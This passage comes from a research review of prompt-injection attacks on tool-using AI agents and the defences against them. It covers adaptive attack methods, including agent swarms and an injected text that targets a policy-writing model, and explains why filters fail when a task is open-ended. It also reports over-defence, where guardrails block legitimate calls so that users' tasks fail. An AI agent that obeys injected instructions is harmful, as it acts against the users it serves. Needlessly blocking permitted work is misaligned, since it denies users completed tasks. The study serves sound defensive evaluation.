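CaMeL's security came with a large loss of clean utility. On GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 15 of the 57 user tasks with CaMeL and 38 with no defence. CaMeL reduced clean utility the most on four of the five models. PIGuard and ProtectAI cut it by between a quarter and a half on every model, even though Ma and colleagues removed only the flagged sentences rather than the whole tool result. DRIFT lowered clean utility by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, but raised it slightly on Gemini.

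Progent and ROPE lost at most about 7 points on the two models in the table, or four tasks out of 57, which could be noise. Ma and colleagues ran each test once, report no confidence intervals, and base their conclusions only on large differences.

### Requests that leave the action open

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much each request leaves to outside content. Some requests give both the action and its details, such as one to change the user's address to a particular one. Others name the action but leave details open, such as one to pay the bill in a file. The least specific leave even the action open, such as one to do everything on a to-do list at a web address.

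The table gives the success rates of the revised attacks on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Action and details given | Details left open | Action left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| ProtectAI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| ROPE | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.3% |

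Filters did worst when the user left the action open. If the agent is supposed to do whatever a to-do list contains, an attacker only has to add an ordinary-looking item. Progent and DRIFT were less affected, since for many such requests they allowed only tools that read information. This protects the user, but it also stops the agent from doing most of what might be on the list. Progent's protection also varied by model. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, 5 of the 24 attacks on requests that left the action open got past it.

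The size of the effect is uncertain because only four user tasks left the action open. The comparison also partly reflects differences between environments, since 13 of the 17 fully specified tasks were in the travel agency, where attacks on the undefended GPT-4o-mini were least successful. The bank had all three kinds of request, and attack success rates against the undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the same order there, at 13.9%, 23.2% and 66.7%, but the last figure comes from a single user task. On AgentDyn, which has 12 tasks that leave the action open, the pattern appeared in two of the three environments.

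Even so, the mechanism is plausible, and users can reduce the risk with little effort by naming the action and as many of its details as they know. Evaluators can report results separately for each kind of request, because an average over mostly specific requests would make a filter look safer than it is for a general assistant.

### Is the strong attacker realistic?

Ma and colleagues object that the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* used advice from human experts, the defences' internal scores and the agent's reasoning. An outsider who plants text in a web page would have none of these. Nasr and colleagues, who wrote the paper, say they wanted to find out whether each defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Security researchers normally assume that attackers know how a system is designed, because secrets about a widely used product tend to leak.

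AutoDojo's results weaken the objection, at least for filters. Its attacker had only six rounds and no inside information, but still got past PIGuard in more than a quarter of cases on GPT-4o-mini. Success rose only slightly with more rounds, from 26.0% after two to 30.8% after twelve. Giving the search PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure lowered success to 23.4%, because the search then focused on getting past the filter and produced texts that were less effective at influencing the agent.

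However, even AutoDojo's attacker can try several texts on the same defended agent without anyone noticing. In practice, a bank might investigate after the first suspicious transfer. Attackers can avoid detection by practising on their own copy of a product, but that is harder if a company has built its agent for internal use.

### Are automated attacks too weak?

Conversely, a defence may survive a test only because the automated attacker was poor. Gradient methods look especially unreliable. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, published in June 2026, search succeeded in 45.2% of runs against the small open model Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1% for a gradient method that had full access to the model's weights. The gradient method worked about as well when random changes replaced the gradient. Surviving gradient attacks is therefore fairly weak evidence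 that a defence works.

The strength of the model that writes the attacks also matters. In the same study, one kind of search succeeded in 0.4% of runs against GPT-5 when GPT-5 Mini wrote the attacks and in 4.7% when GPT-5 wrote them. Even at 4.7% per run, repeated attempts succeeded at least once on 30% of the 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. When the agents used any of three weaker Gemini Flash models, the target, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the first 150 attempts in every scenario. When they used Gemini 4 Argon itself, the target resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and 66% after all 320. An evaluation limited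 to 150 attempts by the weaker models would have missed these failures.

Weak attacks are a particular problem when judging defences that restrict actions, because researchers have tested these defences less. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small Qwen model, using a text designed to persuade the model that writes Progent's rules to allow a harmful call. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time with no defence. With Progent, AgentDojo's standard text succeeded 4.2% of the time and their own text 2.6%. Their text was a weak test because it did worse than the standard one, and they acknowledge that it may have made the agent itself less likely to obey. They wrote it with the defence in mind but didn't revise it in response to the agent's behaviour. Their company also bases its security tools on this kind of defence, so it has a reason to want the defence to work.

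A more demanding test would start from what each defence allows. The attacker could pursue a goal using only permitted tools, imitate a trusted source or try to persuade the user to approve the action. Narisetty and colleagues recommend measuring how often the defence asks for approval during such tests, since every request is another chance for the attacker to mislead the user.

### Do results on older models carry over?

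Attack success depends so heavily on the model that testers can't use results for GPT-4o-mini to predict the risk for a current agent. In the AutoDojo tests, revised attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time on the undefended GPT-4o-mini, 8.7% on GPT-5.4-mini and 1.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Testers also gain little from reusing old attack texts. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, texts that a gradient method had optimised on Qwen3-4B worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

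An attack text reused from an older model is effectively a fixed attack. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the attacks reused from a large public contest succeed against some recent models. But their own search for attacks, which started afresh on each target, succeeded in 34% of scenarios with Gemini 4 Argon and 99% with the open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

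These rates don't measure how often an attacker could steal money or data. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals, such as recording a health measurement while the user was booking a tutor, so that a model couldn't resist an attack simply by recognising a dangerous action. They also gave the attacker partial credit for near misses, which is more feedback than AutoDojo's attacker received.

A defence can prevent fewer additional attacks on a model that already resists most of them, but it can reduce utility just as much as on a more vulnerable model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, PIGuard reduced the success rate of AutoDojo's revised attacks from 1.8% to 0.8%, a difference of about four cases in 389, while clean utility fell from 70.2% to 47.4%.

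Kurakin and colleagues tested the Gemini models without the separate protections that Google can add around them. In every scenario, the attacker wanted the agent to use a tool unrelated to the user's task. A correct tool filter would have removed that tool before the agent read the planted text, however persuasive it was.

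## Measuring what protection costs in usefulness

Removing a tool before the agent starts prevents every attack that needs that tool, but also any legitimate task that turns out to need it. Attack success rates don't measure over-defence like this, where a defence blocks or ignores harmless content or actions and so makes legitimate tasks fail.

### Forms of cost

A defence most obviously reduces usefulness by making tasks fail, which is measured by clean utility. It can also refuse steps along the way. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tests tool-using agents in hostile and harmless conversations. One guard blocked up to 5.9% of harmless calls that would have changed something, depending on the model, and another blocked 18.4% to 38.3%. The second guard also blocked more calls in hostile conversations, so it was stricter, not simply worse.

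When a defence refuses a call, the agent doesn't always fail its task. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences on 1,432 calls that an agent was entitled to make for AgentDojo's user tasks. Progent, with rules written by Claude Sonnet 5, refused 23% of the calls, but in a separate run the agent completed 87.6% of the tasks both with and without Progent. CaMeL refused 41% of the calls, and clean utility fell from 86.6% to 64.9%.

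Some defences inconvenience people or give them more work. Approval prompts interrupt the user, and even well-designed permissions can be a nuisance. The Frontier Model Forum discusses granting a permission for one task and revoking it right after, but notes that this works poorly for recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day. Someone may also have to write policies, which is work that none of the usual measures include. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests on AgentDyn because it would have needed extensive policies for each environment.

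The remaining costs are delay and computing expense, which can be large even when the agent finishes its task.

### Comparing defences on two axes

A simple way to compare defences is to plot clean utility on one axis and attack success on the other. One defence is plainly worse than another if it is no better on either axis and worse on at least one. If each is better on a different axis, the choice depends on how much harm a failed task would do compared with a successful attack.

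*NOMOS* (2026) tests a defence, also called NOMOS, that turns a written policy into a program that checks each tool call. On 16 user tasks, the undefended agent had a clean utility of 79.2%. With tool filtering, clean utility was 58.3% and 11.8% of attacks succeeded. With NOMOS, clean utility was 70.8% and no attacks succeeded. Tool filtering was therefore worse than NOMOS on both utility and security, although the difference in utility is only 6 of 48 runs and could be chance. Repeating the user's request reduced utility almost not at all but let about a third of attacks through, so NOMOS is better than repetition only for someone willing to give up some completed tasks.

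A rough calculation can help with that choice. Let *q* be the share of tasks that come under attack, *h* the harm from a successful attack and *v* the value of a completed task. Ignoring any effect of attacks on the user's task, the stricter defence is worth having if

*q* × *h* × (reduction in attack success) > *v* × (reduction in clean utility)

NOMOS lowers utility by about 8 points and attack success by 33 points. If one task in 1,000 comes under attack, it is worth using when a successful attack does more than about 250 times as much harm as a completed task does good. The harm could easily be that large for bank transfers but not for restaurant recommendations.

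A low attack success rate may be due to the model rather than the defence, so Sharma and colleagues also tested whether each defence would allow calls that the agent never made. Claude Code's auto mode lowered clean utility by only 3.4 points, but it would have allowed every call needed for 74 of 581 attacks. With the same model making the decisions, the figures were 34 of 609 for Progent and 16 of 609 for CaMeL. Auto mode's small loss of utility is partly due to how much it permits.

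### AgentDyn's open-ended tasks

Li and colleagues published AgentDyn in February 2026 because they suspected that existing benchmarks failed to reveal over-defence. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require replanning, so a defence can score well by holding the agent to its first plan. AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from outsiders, so a defence can ignore all outside instructions with little loss of usefulness.

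AgentDyn has 60 user tasks, divided equally among shopping, managing code on GitHub and daily life. Pairing them with 28 attacker goals gives 560 attack cases. The average task takes 7.1 steps, uses about three applications and gives the agent 33 tools, compared with 20 in AgentDojo. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful outside instruction that the agent must follow.

For example, the simulated bank responds to payments above $500 by emailing the user a one-time password. The agent then has to open the inbox, find the password and enter it, even if the user's request didn't mention email. Other helpful instructions include a to-do list in a file and an error message about conflicting versions of some code.

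Li and colleagues also placed the attacks more realistically. AgentDyn puts an attack in a web page's advertisement, where an outsider could plausibly have bought space, whereas AgentDojo can put one in the main text of a page that a trustworthy person wrote.

The table gives the results for GPT-4o, except that Meta SecAlign is a separate model based on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Defence | Clean utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
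|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Tool filtering | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

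With only 60 tasks, each clean utility figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the table can't show that sandwiching helps the agent. The drop from 32 completed tasks with no defence to 18 with DRIFT is probably real, and the larger drops certainly are.

### Why each defence failed

Sandwiching and spotlighting leave all the tools available, so they rarely obstruct a legitimate step. But a model misled by the planted text can still act on it, and with either defence, most of the attacks that worked without it still worked.

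PIGuard and ProtectAI failed to distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones. For example, an agent can't finish a payment if a filter removes the message about the one-time password. PromptGuard 2 let most of the helpful instructions through. When it detected an attack, it discarded the whole tool result, as it did in the tests by Dhouib and colleagues, so its utility was poor only under attack.

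Tool filtering chose tools based on the user's request, so it removed some that became necessary later, such as email in the one-time password example. CaMeL failed for a similar reason. It fixes its program before outside content changes what the agent has to do, which always happens in AgentDyn.

Progent can change its rules during a task, but it had trouble assigning the right permissions among so many tools. Its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool. Such errors are more likely to stop an agent from finishing a long task. If a defence wrongly blocks each necessary call with probability *f*, and the agent can't recover, the chance of getting through *n* calls is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *f* = 5%, the chance is 84% for AgentDojo's average of 3.5 steps and 69% for AgentDyn's 7.1.

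DRIFT did better because its validator can approve departures from the initial plan, but it still failed many tasks because its restrictions came from that plan.

Meta SecAlign looks like the best compromise, but the undefended Llama completed only 10.0% of the tasks. As on AgentDojo, much of the gain probably comes from fewer unusable tool calls. *AttriGuard* (2026), a paper on another defence, traced such calls to small formatting mistakes, such as a missing closing brace. Attack success on AgentDyn fell only from 11.9% to 9.0%, though an agent that can complete more tasks is also better able to complete the attacker's tasks.

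### How far to trust the AgentDyn results

Li and colleagues told the agents to complete every task without asking the user for confirmation, because agents otherwise kept stopping to ask. The results therefore apply to agents working unattended. With a user present, some defences could have had the agent ask for permission instead of refusing, which would have saved some tasks but interrupted the user more often.

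The attacks used AgentDojo's standard fixed text, so the low attack success rates are weak evidence of how often attackers who adapt would succeed. Li and colleagues also tried scenario-specific attacks on three newer models without defences, and these succeeded only 2% to 6% of the time. They acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models and describe AgentDyn mainly as a test of usefulness.

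Li and colleagues chose models for the main comparison that were already old in February 2026, because newer ones had probably been trained on the standard attack. But the loss of utility also appears with newer models. The first two columns below come from Li and colleagues' additional tests, and the third from Xiong and colleagues.

| Clean utility on AgentDyn | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
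|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61.7% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| Tool filtering | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 15.0% | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| DRIFT | 1.7% | 28.3% | 11.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without a defence, the standard attack succeeded at most 5% of the time on these models, so a developer would give up most of the agent's usefulness to stop very few such attacks. Xiong and colleagues' own defence, SecureGARD, did better than the others on Qwen3.8-Flash, but the agent still completed only 26.7% of the tasks.

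One reason to trust the finding is that Hao Li, who led the work on AgentDyn, also led PIGuard and DRIFT, so he had no obvious motive to make either look bad.

### Are predictable tasks a fair use?

AgentDyn arguably tests CaMeL and Progent on work they weren't designed for, since every AgentDyn task requires replanning. A defence that holds the agent to a plan could be a sensible choice for a company whose agent does routine work, such as paying invoices in the same few steps each day.

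The evidence supports this reply for Progent and DRIFT. In *EvoSafeHarness*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the same defences on AgentDojo and AgentDyn with three recent models (MiMo V2.5-Pro, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2). The first and last rows of this table are their averages. The middle rows are estimates of clean utility for a mixture of the two kinds of task.

| Share of AgentDyn-like tasks | No defence | DRIFT | Progent | CaMeL |
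|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (AgentDojo) | 71.5% | 74.6% | 75.3% | 41.0% |
| 20% | 71.9% | 67.5% | 62.2% | 32.8% |
| 50% | 72.4% | 56.8% | 42.5% | 20.5% |
| 100% (AgentDyn) | 73.3% | 38.9% | 9.7% | 0.0% |

On AgentDojo, DRIFT and Progent don't measurably reduce the agent's usefulness. With Progent, the agent loses about 10 points if a fifth of the tasks are open-ended, and 30 if half are. Developers can estimate their own share of open-ended tasks by checking how often the necessary tools and steps were clear from past requests. The estimated loss will be rough, because AgentDyn's open-ended tasks are also longer and involve more tools.

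CaMeL is harder to justify on these grounds, because it lost 30 points even on AgentDojo. The loss seems to vary a lot by model. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, it was 21.6 points with Claude Sonnet 5 but only 4.1 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Open-ended tasks may not require this trade-off. EvoSafeHarness uses a language model to write protective software for a particular agent, test it on both harmless tasks and attacks, and revise it. The version developed on AgentDojo completed 75.0% of AgentDyn's tasks with no successful attacks. The result is promising, but EvoSafeHarness shares an author with AgentDyn and DRIFT, and nobody has reported an independent test. On a different benchmark, an attacker with 16 attempts per task succeeded against EvoSafeHarness in 17.9% of cases.

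### Guardrails that mistake legitimate tool use for an attack

Some newer defences try to avoid depending on a plan by checking what caused each tool call. They treat a call as suspicious if it seems to come from text in a tool result rather than from the user's request. But legitimate calls often depend on tool results too. For example, a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice may expect it to look up her account number.

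Ahad, Hossain and colleagues isolated this problem with 24 matched cases in *Influence Is Not Authority* (August 2026). In each, the agent took the same authorised action, and the only difference was whether the user or a legitimate tool had supplied a necessary value, such as the account number. They also made an unauthorised version of each action, for example with a different recipient.

They scored each action by removing the user's request and the outside text in turn, to see how much each supported the action. A lower score meant more support from the outside text, which made the action look more like an attack. When the value came from the tool instead of the user, the score was lower in all 24 cases, by an average of 1.18 with a Llama model as the scorer. The unauthorised actions scored only 0.53 lower than the authorised ones that used a tool. A Gemma model gave similar results.

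The score contains information about attacks, but no cutoff worked well. When Ahad and colleagues set the cutoff to avoid every false alarm, it caught only 25% of the unauthorised actions with Llama and 38% with Gemma.

They then tested two complete defences. AgentWatcher uses a language model to judge the text that influenced an action. On 200 attack inputs, it cut attack success from 16% to zero, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 60% to 28%. Part of this drop may occur because, after an alarm, the software deletes earlier tool results as well as cancelling the call. In the matched cases, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorised actions when the outside text agreed with the user, but all 24 when that text contained a conflicting instruction.

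AttriGuard rewrites tool results to weaken any commands in them, so that "you should send the report" becomes a statement about what the text says. It then reruns the agent's step. If the rerun produces the same call, the call goes ahead. Most other calls go to a language model for review. Ahad and colleagues found that AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones. The difference could be chance, but a useful check should block far more unauthorised actions than authorised ones. Of the calls it reviewed, the language model blocked 85% of the unauthorised ones and 66% of the authorised ones, but more than half of all unauthorised calls were unchanged in the rerun and went ahead without review.

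These block rates don't translate directly into failed tasks. In a test of 14 tasks that ran to completion with conflicting text present, AttriGuard reduced the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%. The share of runs with the outcome the user wanted rose from 54.3% to 67.1%, but this increase could be due to chance. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised action, the agent usually went back to the right one, but in all nine cases where AttriGuard blocked an authorised action, the agent failed to achieve the user's goal.

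The study is small, and Ahad and colleagues wrote the matched cases to expose the problem, so the false-alarm rates don't predict how often false alarms would occur in ordinary use. They also used only one conflicting instruction and had to reconstruct the scoring method from a published description.

### Delay and computing expense

Defences that call extra models take longer and use more tokens. The table shows measurements from 2026 on AgentDojo, all with Qwen3-Max as the agent's model.

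| Defence | Time per task without it | Time per task with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence | 6.3 s | 10.3 s | 1.6 |
| CaMeL | 6.3 s | 81.7 s | 12.9 |
| AgentSentry, harmless tasks | 17.1 s | 38.0 s | 2.2 |

The first two rows come from Li, Cao and Xiao, and the third from *AgentSentry* (2026). The undefended agent took almost three times as long in the second experiment, so the ratios are a better comparison than the times in seconds, though the tasks also differed.

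CaMeL is slow because it repeatedly calls a model to write and correct its program, and it used more tokens than any other defence compared in *AgentSys* (2026). ToolFence is faster because ordinary software approves any call that matches its permissions, and a model reviews only the rest. AgentSentry replays parts of a task to check whether a tool result is steering the agent, which causes most of its delay. It also increased the tokens used on harmless tasks from about 4,700 to 11,700.

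A defence can slow an agent down or speed it up. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Task Shield, which uses another model to supervise the agent, took up to 3.1 times as long as no defence, while Progent and tool filtering took less than 85% as long. A faster run isn't necessarily better, because an agent that loses access to its tools may give up sooner.

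Dividing the average time per attempt by the share of tasks completed gives a fairer measure than the average time alone. In AttriGuard's tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash under attack, one detector cut the average time from 11.5 to 8.6 seconds. But the agent completed only 19.7% of its tasks with the detector, compared with 33.2% without it, so the time per completed task rose from about 35 seconds to 44.
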